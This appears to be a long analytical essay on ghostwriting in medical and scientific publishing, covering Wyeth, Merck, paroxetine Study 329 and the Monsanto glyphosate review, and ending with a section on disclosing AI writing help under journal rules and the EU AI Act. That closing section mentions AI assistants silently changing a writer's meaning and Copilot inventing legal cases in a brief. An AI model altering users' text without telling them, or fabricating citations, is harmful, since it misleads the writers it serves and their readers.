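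### How an article can mislead without false data

Few sentences in these articles are plainly false. Studies of hormones and breast cancer, for example, really had produced conflicting results. But the articles were biased because they applied different standards of evidence to different questions.

A ghostwritten review from 2000 cited "remarkable consistency among epidemiologic studies" as evidence that hormone therapy protects against heart disease. These were observational studies, which compare women who chose to take hormones with women who did not. If the women who took hormones were already healthier or better off, the studies could all show a benefit that the hormones did not cause. HERS, a randomised trial, had already found no benefit in women with heart disease. The review did acknowledge that randomised trials had not confirmed a protective effect.

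A 2001 article called the evidence on long-term use and breast cancer inconclusive, stressing the lack of large randomised trials. The articles therefore treated observational studies as good enough to support a benefit but not to establish a harm, an inconsistency that a doctor who read only one of them could not have noticed.

The 2001 article also said that more than half of the studies from the previous 25 years had found either no increase in breast cancer risk or a decrease. Counting studies this way is a weak test. If there were a real increase and each study had only a 40% chance of detecting it, about 60% would miss it, and the article's statement would still be true.

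The academic's name made the company's claims more persuasive. DesignWrite told Wyeth that clinicians relied heavily on journal articles for credible product information. Doctors can allow for Wyeth's interest in a claim published under its own name, but the same claim under a professor's name looks like an independent opinion. Several such articles under different names look like agreement among independent experts, even if they all come from one plan.

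Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on its largest single effort, which consisted of a meeting in Philadelphia in April 2001, a journal supplement based on the meeting, and accreditation that let doctors count the supplement towards their continuing education. Wyeth and DesignWrite chose the speakers and their topics, and DesignWrite turned the speakers' slides into articles. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, so the whole effort cost about $3.23 per physician. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and said that the opinions were the authors' own, but it did not mention DesignWrite.

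Fugh-Berman thinks that messages like these almost certainly contributed to the use of hormones by millions of women who had no medical need for them. That is plausible, but the files can't show how large the contribution was, because sales representatives were also promoting the pills and many doctors had read the observational studies themselves. Fugh-Berman and colleagues later analyzed opinion pieces on hormone therapy and found a possible link between an author's industry funding and a promotional tone. That is evidence about funding rather than ghostwriting, and the link may exist because companies fund people who already like their products.

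### Rofecoxib, sertraline and paroxetine

Documents about other drugs show that Wyeth's methods were not unusual. Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as the painkiller Vioxx until 2004, led to lawsuits over heart attacks and strokes. In a 2008 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ross, Hill and colleagues described Merck's part in writing about the drug, drawing on about 250 documents (Medical Xpress, 2008). They had access to Merck's internal files because they were paid consultants to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to The Rheumatologist.

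Merck's employees wrote up the clinical trials, but the published papers often listed an academic as first author, according to EASE's *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting* (2008), a summary by a European association of science editors. One document had the placeholder "External author?" where the expert's name would go, according to Bartz's *JAMA article on ghostwriting medical studies*. If the employees were still listed as later authors, this was guest authorship but not ghostwriting. Review articles were worse, because their writers often went unacknowledged. Ross and colleagues found that 22 of 24 trial papers disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had taken money from the company.

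*Interface between Authorship, Industry and Science in the Domain of Therapeutics* (Healy and Cattell, 2003) compared two sets of articles on the antidepressant sertraline, one coordinated by a medical communications company and one not. The coordinated articles received about 20 citations each on average, and the others fewer than 4. This is some of the best evidence that such papers were influential, but it doesn't show that ghostwriting made them so. The coordinated articles were about three times as long, and their named authors had published about twice as much, so they might have attracted more citations even if those academics had written every word. Coordination by a company also doesn't prove that a ghost author wrote a particular article.

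The paroxetine case shows most clearly how selective reporting can change a result. In 2001, a paper on a trial called Study 329 concluded that the drug, which GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil, was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. A writer at a communications company had drafted the paper but was credited only for editorial assistance. In 2008, Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield compared the paper with internal documents and found that paroxetine had not done significantly better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes named in the trial's plan. The trial's researchers had tested at least 19 other outcomes, and the drug did better on four.

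Testing many outcomes makes a lucky one likely. If a drug does nothing, and each of 27 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

The outcomes in Study 329 were not independent, since they measured the same patients' moods in different ways. The same chance variation could therefore have produced several positive results.

In 2015, a team writing in the *BMJ* reanalysed the trial from the company's own records and found that paroxetine had worked no better than the placebo. The drug had also produced a "clinically significant" increase in suicidal thoughts and actions, as quoted by Gizmodo. The journal that published the original paper added an expression of concern on September 30, 2025, after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. Peter Doshi, a senior editor at the *BMJ*, called the notice "devoid of detail", according to Retraction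 Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

Hiding the ghostwriter's role in Study 329 made it harder for readers to see how closely the company had been involved in deciding what the paper said. The case doesn't show that she caused the selective reporting, because academics can choose which outcomes to report without a ghostwriter's help.

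### The glyphosate review

A similar case outside medicine took 25 years to reach a retraction and is still disputed. In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The review concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Its named authors were Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto, which made Roundup.

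Emails from a lawsuit became public in 2017. In a 2015 email, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto's staff write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way. In a May 2000 email, a Monsanto official thanked seven employees for work that included "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the authors, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025).

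Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the journal's retraction notice appeared online in November 2025. Martin van den Berg, the editor responsible, gave several reasons: Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the article without readers being told, the authors might have had undisclosed conflicts of interest, and their conclusions on cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies although other research existed. Williams, the only surviving author, did not reply to him.

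Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the acknowledgements covered the company's role because they thanked its scientists for "significant contributions" to exposure assessments and for scientific support. But the acknowledgements did not credit any of them with writing part of the review. Williams' college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence of ghostwriting. However, two emails written 15 years apart describe Monsanto employees as having done some of the writing, though they don't establish how much.

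In July 2026, 66 scientists called on the journal to reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that the retraction notice identified no scientific error. They say that the missing unpublished studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the review disclosed this limitation, and that later assessments which included those studies reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority said that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its assessment.

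These are reasonable arguments that the review's conclusion could be right, and the retraction takes no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to be. But even if the conclusion is correct, the authorship was dishonest, because readers had taken the review as the judgement of three outsiders. Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) recounts that a 2011 Canadian Forest Service publication referred to the review and called such reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" the most credible sources of information.

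Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who wrote the Undark article and asked for the retraction, found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited works on glyphosate. The vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its origins. When some Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, others objected because a peer-reviewed journal had published the review and never retracted it. As with sertraline, the citations show how far the paper spread, but a long, early review might have become a standard reference even if it had not been ghostwritten.

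The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating two more glyphosate papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Helmut Greim was the lead author of one, published in 2015. He also signed the call to reverse the retraction, and that call cites the 2015 paper as support for the 2000 review. The 2015 paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author, so any hidden help would be in addition to his. The other is a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones report that the EPA kept relying on this paper despite having known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote it. Kirkland denies this and says the paper states that he and Kier were solely responsible for its content. Heydens' email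 is poor evidence either way, because it only proposed their names for a future paper.

### Why it took lawsuits

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other, including emails and drafts that a journal never sees. These files do not automatically become public. In the Wyeth litigation, the journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal them by arguing that ghostwriting undermines public health. The rofecoxib papers also came from litigation. Fortune (2017) reported the Monsanto claims the day after a federal court in San Francisco made the files in that case public.

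Peer review was unlikely to catch any of this, because reviewers judge a manuscript's content, which doesn't show who wrote it. When a reviewer wanted to change a statement that estrogen had not been definitively shown to cause breast cancer, DesignWrite's ghostwriter replied that the suggestion was "not justified". The reviewer could not have known that the reply came from a company Wyeth was paying. One of the two people who reviewed the 2001 supplement for the journal later signed a ghostwritten article for Wyeth.

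The academics who signed ghostwritten articles were best placed to expose the practice, but they would have had to reveal their own involvement. A few others reported being invited to sign articles that someone else had written. Several who had accepted such invitations defended their involvement once it became known.

Even after the files were public, nobody was responsible for sending them to the journals. Van den Berg said he received no complaint about the glyphosate review until Kaurov and Oreskes wrote in July 2025. His investigation then took a month. He said the journal could have retracted the review in 2017.

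Lawsuits also give a skewed picture of ghostwriting. People sue over products they believe have hurt them, so ghostwritten papers about harmless drugs mostly stay hidden. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, told AFP that he was sure there were many more ghostwritten papers, but they were very difficult to find without going deep into litigation. Court files can prove that a company ghostwrote a particular article, but researchers need surveys of authors to estimate how common the practice was.

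### Writers whom the paper names

Professional medical writers object to calling all paid help "ghostwriting." Many researchers are poor or slow writers, and some write in a second language. A professional can turn their results into a clear report and check it against the journal's requirements while leaving the decisions to them. A writer is not a ghostwriter if the paper discloses the writer's name and who paid. DesignWrite also sold a service closer to this, charging $10,000 to edit a manuscript that an author or another agency had written.

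Some evidence suggests that professional medical writers improve papers. Gattrell, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Professional medical writing support and the quality of randomised controlled trial reporting*, compared 110 trial reports that acknowledged a medical writer with 123 that did not. They checked for 12 details that authors often leave out, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Of the reports with a writer, 39.1% gave at least half of these details in full, compared with 21.1% of the others. Peer reviewers also found the English acceptable more often when a writer was acknowledged (81.1% of cases, compared with 47.9%).

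Several of the researchers worked for a medical communications company, and the trials that could afford a writer may already have been better organised. The comparison also concerns how completely papers describe trials. A complete description makes a trial easier to judge, but it doesn't rule out a slanted conclusion. Most of Wyeth's articles were reviews and commentaries, so a checklist for reporting trials wouldn't have helped much with them.

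In another study that medical writers cite, Woolley and colleagues (2011) found that only three of 213 papers that journals had retracted for misconduct declared a medical writer. This is weaker evidence, because a ghostwritten paper would count as having no medical writer.

Ross and colleagues proposed that authors disclose when a company had drafted their paper, but did not ask companies to stop drafting papers. Medical News Today quotes their suggested wording, which begins "drafting of the manuscript was done by representatives from XYZ, Inc." and adds that the authors made critical revisions. Readers of the Wyeth reviews would have learned from this disclosure who wrote the first draft, but not that the marketing department had chosen the message before anyone looked for an author.

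## Did the rules adopted after the ghostwriting scandals work?

Medical journals already had rules on authorship when lawsuits exposed ghostwriting by Wyeth and Merck. Editors, drug companies and the US government later tightened these rules or added new ones, but nearly all the rules depend on authors to report honestly who did the work. Authors now acknowledge hired writers more often, but there is little good evidence that hidden authorship fell much. People who broke the rules rarely faced consequences.

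### What the rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who has:

- contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
- drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
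- approved the final version; and
- agreed to be accountable for all of it.

Everyone who meets all four conditions should be an author, and nobody else should. That excludes a professor who only signs a finished article. It usually excludes hired writers too, because writing help alone doesn't count as authorship. The acknowledgements should list these writers and what they did, and the paper should also report who funded the work.

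Contribution statements list what each author did. A guest author willing to appear in the byline might hesitate to claim in print that they analysed the data. The ICMJE strongly encourages journals to have a policy on such statements but doesn't require one.

The industry's own Good Publication Practice guidelines appeared in 2003. They tell companies to apply the same authorship criteria to employees and outside researchers, and to make clear the company's role in analysing the data and preparing the paper. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues noted in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (2007) that only six drug companies had endorsed the guidelines by then.

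In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010 requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports. These can show that a professor took consulting fees from a drug's maker, but not who wrote the professor's article about the drug. They also can't reveal guest authors who put their names on articles without being paid, as Wyeth's apparently did.

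### Did hidden authorship become less common?

Two surveys asked corresponding authors in six medical journals who had actually contributed to their articles. *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (Flanagin, Carey and colleagues, 1998) covered articles from 1996. Wislar and colleagues, including Flanagin, repeated the survey for articles from 2008. *Ghost guardians* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011) and *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) give the later results.

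| | Articles from 1996 | Articles from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who replied | 809 of 1,179 (69%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Articles with a ghost author | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Articles with a guest author | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Articles with either or both | 29.1% | 21.0% |

The fall in reported ghost authorship was statistically significant, but it depends on how a few people answered. At the 1996 rate, about 72 of the 630 respondents in the second survey would have reported a ghost author, and about 50 did. If about twenty more had a ghost author but didn't report it, the real rate did not fall. That is possible, because ghostwriting had become more embarrassing to admit.

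The two surveys also had only three journals in common. Besides those, the first covered three smaller journals that published supplements, the format Wyeth used for its most expensive effort. The second replaced these with the *Lancet*, *PLoS Medicine* and *Nature Medicine*.

A survey of medical writers suggests that some of the improvement was real. The share of their contributions that went unacknowledged fell from 62% in 2005 to 42% in 2008. These figures are also self-reported, and they cover only papers that had a professional writer, so they don't show what share of all articles were ghostwritten.

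Gøtzsche and colleagues looked for ghost authors by comparing published papers with the trials' protocols, or research plans, rather than relying on anyone to confess. They studied 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994–95. They counted a paper as having a ghost author if someone who had written the protocol, analysed the statistics or written the paper was not named anywhere in the paper, including the acknowledgements. By that definition, 33 of the 44 papers (75%) had a ghost author. The figure rose to 40 (91%) when the researchers also counted people who were only thanked but should have been listed as authors.

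The 75% figure is not a rate of ghostwriting, though people often cite it as one. In 31 trials, the ghosts were statisticians. None of the protocols mentioned a medical writer, so the method could hardly have detected a company like DesignWrite. Wager's commentary *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* (2007) also described the study's definition as only loosely based on the ICMJE's, under which a statistician who never reviewed or approved the paper would not qualify as an author. Gøtzsche and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that whoever does the analysis should get the chance to review and approve the paper, a position consistent with the ICMJE's current text.

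Definitions affect the figures for guest authors just as much. In the survey *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, 14.7% of respondents thought their paper had a guest author, but 41.9% reported a coauthor who had done only tasks that don't justify authorship under the guidelines. *And the credit goes to …*, a later survey of social scientists, applied the ICMJE criteria to nearly 1,900 papers and found ghost authors on about 3% and guest authors on about 43%. Neither survey's results can be compared directly with the 17.6% from medical journals in 2008.

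Response rates can also be much lower. Matawlie, Arjun Sharma and colleagues heard from only 22% of the authors they contacted for *Honorary authorship in high-impact journals in anaesthesia and pain medicine* (2021).

Stretton (2014), in *Systematic review on the primary and secondary reporting*, concluded that there was limited evidence on how common ghostwriting is, and that later papers often misreported that evidence. For example, Gøtzsche and colleagues give the 1996 rate of ghost authorship as 13%, perhaps because they added the 13 articles with both a ghost and a guest author to a total that already included them.

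More recent evidence shows that thanking writers has become routine but is far from universal. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (Bernisson, 2026) covers 29,911 papers connected with medical writing, of which 25,423 acknowledge it. Most of these papers were included because they mentioned medical writing, so they can't show how often papers leave it out. Another 4,784 came from the websites of communications and research companies or from lists in litigation files. Of these, 18% thanked such a company in the acknowledgements and 33.6% had one in the byline, so at least about 48% named no company in either place.

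The share that were ghostwritten may be lower than 48%, because some of these companies also run studies or analyse data and may have helped with something other than the writing. An automated search of acknowledgements can also miss names. But the companies themselves list these papers as their work, and a reader of many of them would not know that a company had been involved.

### How a paper can follow the rules and still mislead

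Suppose a drug company decides what a review article should conclude, a hired writer drafts it, and a professor then comments on the draft and signs it. The ICMJE's conditions would apply roughly like this:

| Condition | Hired writer | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to design, data or interpretation | Doubtful, if the company set the plan | Arguable, if the comments concern what the evidence means |
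| Drafting or critical review | Yes | Yes, if the comments are substantial |
| Final approval | No, unless someone asks for it | Yes |
| Accountability | No, unless someone asks for it | Yes, by signing |

A guest author who joined last might pass the ICMJE's authorship test even though the person who wrote most of the article fails it. Approving a draft alone is not enough. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* (Stern and Lemmens, 2011) argues that someone who reads an article and offers minor comments hasn't met either of the first two conditions. But the ICMJE doesn't define how much is "substantial", so a guest author can claim to have done enough without telling an obvious lie.

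The conditions also apply only to individuals, so they don't cover a marketing department that chose the message. Bosch and colleagues point out that a professor's contribution matters little if the company put its message into the draft before choosing the professor.

Acknowledgements can be vague. The Study 329 paper on paroxetine, for example, credited the writer who drafted it with "editorial assistance". EASE's *Ghostwriting in drug marketing* (2016) summarises a *BMJ* article in which Matheson argues that the industry has narrowed the definition of ghostwriting to make its practices look legitimate. If the definition covers only unacknowledged writing, a company can avoid it by acknowledging the writer and changing nothing else.

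Nobody routinely checks whether any of this is true. Under the ICMJE's recommendations, editors aren't responsible for deciding who qualifies as an author, and the researchers' institutions should investigate disputes. But a guest author and a company that both want the arrangement have no reason to dispute it. Bero, a researcher quoted in Inside Higher Ed, argued that journals would keep missing ghostwriting unless they asked about it explicitly.

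The design of contribution forms may matter, but the evidence is mixed. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* (2004) compared three journals that used different forms. Based on the published contributions, 21.5% of authors in *Annals of Internal Medicine* did not meet the ICMJE's authorship criteria, compared with 9.5% in the *BMJ* and 0.5% in *JAMA*. *JAMA* may have had almost no guest authors, or its form may have made it easier for them to give the right answers. Wislar and colleagues found no difference in inappropriate authorship between journals that required contribution statements and those that didn't, which suggests the statements did little to deter it.

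Some publishers also have a financial reason not to look closely for ghostwriting. Bernisson found that InScience Communications, a medical writing company owned by Springer Nature, had worked on at least 119 papers in Springer Nature journals. In 2015, the publisher Taylor & Francis offered the opioid maker Mallinckrodt discounts in exchange for 15 manuscripts.

### Who has been punished?

According to Stern and Lemmens, the World Association of Medical Editors' policy is that a journal that discovers ghostwriting should publish a notice naming the companies and the submitting author, and alert the author's institution. *PLoS Medicine* called for retractions and bans on future submissions. But as of 2011, Stern and Lemmens knew of no university that had publicly sanctioned an academic for ghostwriting. Many universities had no clear rule to enforce. In *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical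 Centers in the United States*, Lacasse and Leo (2010) found that only 10 of 50 centres explicitly prohibited ghostwriting.

Companies have paid the largest penalties, for how they promoted drugs. Pfizer paid $430 million in 2004 over its Warner-Lambert unit's marketing of gabapentin for unapproved uses. The lawsuit alleged, among other things, that the company had paid doctors to put their names on ghostwritten articles. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading journal article. That article, which reported on Study 329, carried no warning until 2025, and the journal still hasn't retracted it. A lawyer sued to have it retracted, but a judge dismissed the case without ruling on whether the article was fraudulent. According to Retraction Watch, the judge found that the lawyer had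 no standing because he hadn't shown that a journal article was a consumer good under the relevant law.

The retracted glyphosate review is a rare case of a journal acting mainly on authorship, though the journal took eight years to do so. Retraction Watch reports that three other papers listing Gary Williams as an author received expressions of concern and long corrections in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement.

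Bernisson also checked 229 papers from companies' publication lists in litigation files, including those of Mallinckrodt and the tobacco company Philip Morris. None had been retracted or received an expression of concern, and there is no sign that the journals reached a finding against any of them. Being on such a list is a good reason to check a paper, though it doesn't prove that the paper was ghostwritten or wrong.

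Journals can retract many papers over authorship when they have the evidence and a reason to use it. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) reports that *Science of the Total Environment* retracted 165 papers this year, most of them for suspicious changes to the author list or conflicts of interest among editors. A journal's own records show changes to an author list but not a ghostwriter's drafts. Web of Science, an important index, had also recently dropped the journal over the quality of its articles.

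### Stronger proposals

One alternative is to credit everyone by role, whether or not they qualify as authors. The journal *Neurology* went further and required papers to list as an author anyone who wrote the first draft or answered the reviewers' comments. DesignWrite's writers did both for Wyeth, so this rule would have required listing them as authors. One objection is that authorship is supposed to mean accountability, and a writer can't always vouch for data they have never seen. Crediting writers by role without calling them authors avoids this problem, but as the ICMJE notes, it leaves open how much work qualifies someone as an author. Both approaches fail if the company conceals the writer's involvement.

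Banning ghostwritten papers would remove the reward for hiding who wrote them, but a journal has to detect them first. Borgert and colleagues' main objection to retracting the glyphosate review is that retraction also removes results that may be correct. For a reader who needs to know whether a weedkiller causes cancer, correcting the record of who wrote the paper may be more useful than removing it. But if a correction is the worst that can happen, a company risks little by ghostwriting a paper.

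In the debate *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (2009), Gøtzsche proposed treating ghostwriting as scientific misconduct, which would give universities a procedure for investigating it. The US government defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and ghostwriting fits awkwardly because the ghostwriter has agreed to let someone else take the credit. The stronger argument for including it is that readers haven't agreed to this arrangement. Stern and Lemmens suspect that universities also fear where an investigation would lead, since heads of departments and laboratories often sign papers to which they contributed little. The surveys support that suspicion, because they suggest that a strict rule on guest authorship could implicate researchers named on a large share of medical papers.

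Stern and Lemmens propose making guest authors legally liable. Many journals require authors to sign a form confirming that they meet the ICMJE's conditions. Stern and Lemmens argue that a guest author who signs this form commits fraud, because the guest makes a false statement to gain something valuable, the journal publishes the article because of that statement, and subscribers pay for an article that doesn't meet the journal's standards. If a guest author does this for two or more articles for the same product, readers might be able to sue together under RICO, a US law against organised crime that allows triple damages.

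The damages would be small. In their example, a subscription costs $100 a year and the journal publishes 100 articles, so one fraudulent article costs each subscriber $1. With 20,000 subscribers, the total would be $20,000, or $60,000 when tripled. Bosch and colleagues support the theory but doubt that any law firm would take such a difficult case for so little. Stern and Lemmens rely more on the threat of a lawsuit, which might frighten an academic even if few cases ever reached court.

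Bosch and colleagues suggest adding guest authors as defendants when injured patients sue a drug company. This would cost little extra, and the damages could be large. But patients would have to show that the ghostwritten article was misleading and that their doctor had relied on it, at least indirectly, so the approach wouldn't work for articles whose claims were accurate. In 2012, Bosch and colleagues knew of no case that had named a guest author as a defendant.

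Courts can also penalise a company for using a ghostwritten article as evidence, as the US Supreme Court did in 1944. In the 1920s, employees of the glass company Hartford-Empire wrote an article praising its method of moulding glass and found a union president to sign it. The company used the article to obtain a patent, and then to win an appeal against a competitor, Hazel-Atlas. When the ghostwriting came to light in Hartford's files years later, the company argued that the article's claims were true. The Supreme Court replied that "truth needs no disguise" and overturned the earlier judgment. Hartford lost the patent, and the lawyers who had used the article lost the right to practise before the Patent Office. This remedy punishes the deception itself, but only if a company relies on the article in court.

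### Making statements worth trusting

The record supports naming helpers, but naming them is not much use without saying what they did. The glyphosate review acknowledged Monsanto's scientists, but according to the retraction notice, quoted by the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026), nobody could tell which parts Monsanto's employees had written or how far the company had influenced the conclusions. A more useful statement would have identified who wrote the first draft, who chose the subject and the message, and who had the final say over changes. Langdon-Neuner (2008), who edited the European medical writers' journal, also argued in *Medical Ghost-Writing* that the wording of an acknowledgement mattered and that disclosure would not solve the problem without access to the raw data. The ICMJE added a section on authors' access to data in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026).

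Specific statements are also easier to check. "Editorial assistance" could mean anything from correcting commas to writing the whole paper, but dated files can show whether someone wrote the first draft, as they claim. Journals could ask a random sample of authors for early drafts, contracts with writing companies and the statistical report. Gøtzsche and colleagues showed that protocols alone can reveal missing contributors, and recommended making protocols public and naming the intended authors and statisticians in them. Drafts can be faked or withheld, so these checks would catch careless and reluctant authors more reliably than those determined to deceive.

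The evidence on penalties is the weakest because journals and universities have hardly tried them. It is therefore unclear how well penalties would deter ghostwriting, but much of it went undisclosed under rules without them. It makes sense to penalise false statements rather than the help itself, since professional writers can improve papers and honest authors would then have no reason to hide their involvement. If a paper's findings hold up, the journal could correct the authorship and keep the paper available, and whoever signed the false statement could face a ban from submitting or an investigation by their university.

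## What should disclosure of AI writing help say?

Readers of a ghostwritten article needed to know who wrote the first draft, who chose the message and who had the final say. Ruth could truthfully answer "I did" to all three about her letter about Mill Lane. But if she hasn't noticed that the assistant changed "close" to "consider closing", readers will still misunderstand what she wants, and most disclosure rules do little to prevent that.

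### What journals, newsrooms and courts require

The broadest rules cover any use of AI. In January 2026, the ICMJE added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, authors submitting a paper should disclose whether they used AI tools to produce it, with no exemption for editing. The machine-learning conference ICLR likewise told authors to disclose any use of a language model for its 2026 meeting. But Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, exempts "AI-assisted copy editing", which includes improving readability, grammar and tone.

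An exemption for copy-editing makes sense for changes like comma fixes, but it relies on writers knowing that the assistant did nothing more. The Oregon lawyer whose brief came back from Copilot with invented cases could have thought the exemption covered him. Ruth might not notice the change to "consider closing", or might call it a matter of tone. It would be better to base disclosure on something the writer can't easily miss, such as whether the assistant rewrote whole sentences or only pointed out errors for the writer to fix.

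Journals also differ in how much detail they want. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* sets a minimum of naming the tool and its purpose. In *Preparing your materials*, a Cambridge University Press journal also asks for the version, the dates of use and how other people can get the tool. In its *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, a journal on the Turkish platform DergiPark also asks which portions AI helped to create, review, revise or edit.

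Knowing which portions of a text AI helped write is more useful to most readers than knowing the version of the software. Even someone with the same version would often get a different rewrite, because the software usually picks words partly at random. Readers would learn more from the prompt, but journals rarely ask for it. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Philippine medical journal PJOHNS, requires the full prompt only when AI has generated research results.

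News organisations mostly set their own disclosure rules. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers react to statements adapted from newsrooms such as Britain's *Mirror* and the Danish broadcaster DR. Its detailed statement for a lightly edited article lists what the AI did, confirms that a journalist approved the text and gives an address for reporting errors.

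Hardly anyone can check disclosure statements. An editor who has never seen the first draft can't tell whether an author who declared "language editing" used AI only for that. The ICMJE warns that hiding AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances, but someone has to discover it first.

Disclosure in court filings is easier to check when the question is accuracy. In 2023, the Texas federal judge Brantley Starr began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. An opposing lawyer can test the second claim by looking up the cases, but nobody can check what Ruth meant to ask of the council that way.

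### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and two of its duties concern writing. The first requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark generated text so that software can recognise it. They can do this with a watermark, for instance, which is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers wouldn't notice. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text, according to Uuk's *The Watermarking Era* (2026).

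The second duty applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. They must label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Each duty has an exception. Providers don't have to mark text when the AI only assists with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Deployers don't have to label text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

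The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, explain how it interprets these exceptions. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They treat grammar correction and translation as exempt, along with minor polishing that doesn't change a text's substance, meaning, style or messaging. Summaries need a mark, as do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

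By that test, an edit from "close" to "consider closing" probably needs a mark because it changes what Ruth is asking for, even though it looks like light polishing. The case is even clearer for the grammar edit that reversed the comparison between benefits and drawbacks in the student essay.

To apply the exception precisely, though, the provider's software would have to detect when the meaning had changed, and models asked to check edits often miss such changes. A provider could avoid this problem by marking every rewrite. But a mark shows only that AI produced some of the wording, so a reader who detected it wouldn't learn that the conclusion had changed. The Commission also treats very short outputs, such as single words, as outside the marking duty, so an inline suggestion of "not" might need no mark even if it reversed the writer's position.

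The labelling duty depends on who publishes the text. Suppose Mill Lane is in Ireland. Ruth would probably not have to label her letter, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If a staff columnist made the same argument, the columnist's newspaper would be the deployer. The column would probably count as public-interest text, since the Commission's examples of such text include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision.

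If the columnist polishes her column with AI before her editor reviews it, the newspaper doesn't have to label it. The review has to be done by someone with relevant knowledge who examines the substance and checks the facts, not just the spelling. If the assistant changes anything of substance after the editor has approved the column, the exception no longer applies.

An editor could do everything the Commission expects and still miss the change. The sentence "The council should consider closing Mill Lane" contains no factual error, and only someone who had seen the columnist's draft would know that she wanted the council to do more than consider it. The exception ensures that someone is responsible for the column without ensuring that it gives her opinion.

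Breaking either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities that enforce the Act. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has confirmed as adequate (Faegre Drinker, *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*, 2026).

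### How far the comparison with ghostwriting holds

In both cases, a person signs text that someone or something else partly wrote, and readers usually don't know. The two cases differ in ways that affect what a disclosure should say.

| | Wyeth's ghostwritten articles | A letter edited by an ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains? | Wyeth promotes its pills, and the academic gets a publication | The writer saves effort, and the provider gets a customer whichever side the letter takes |
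| Does the signer know what someone else wrote? | Largely, since the draft arrives from a company | The writer knows the assistant helped but may not know what it changed |
| Did a third party choose the message? | Yes, Wyeth's marketing department | Usually not, because the shift is a side effect of training |
| What records survive? | Plans, emails and drafts in company files | The writer's draft and chat history, if the writer keeps them |
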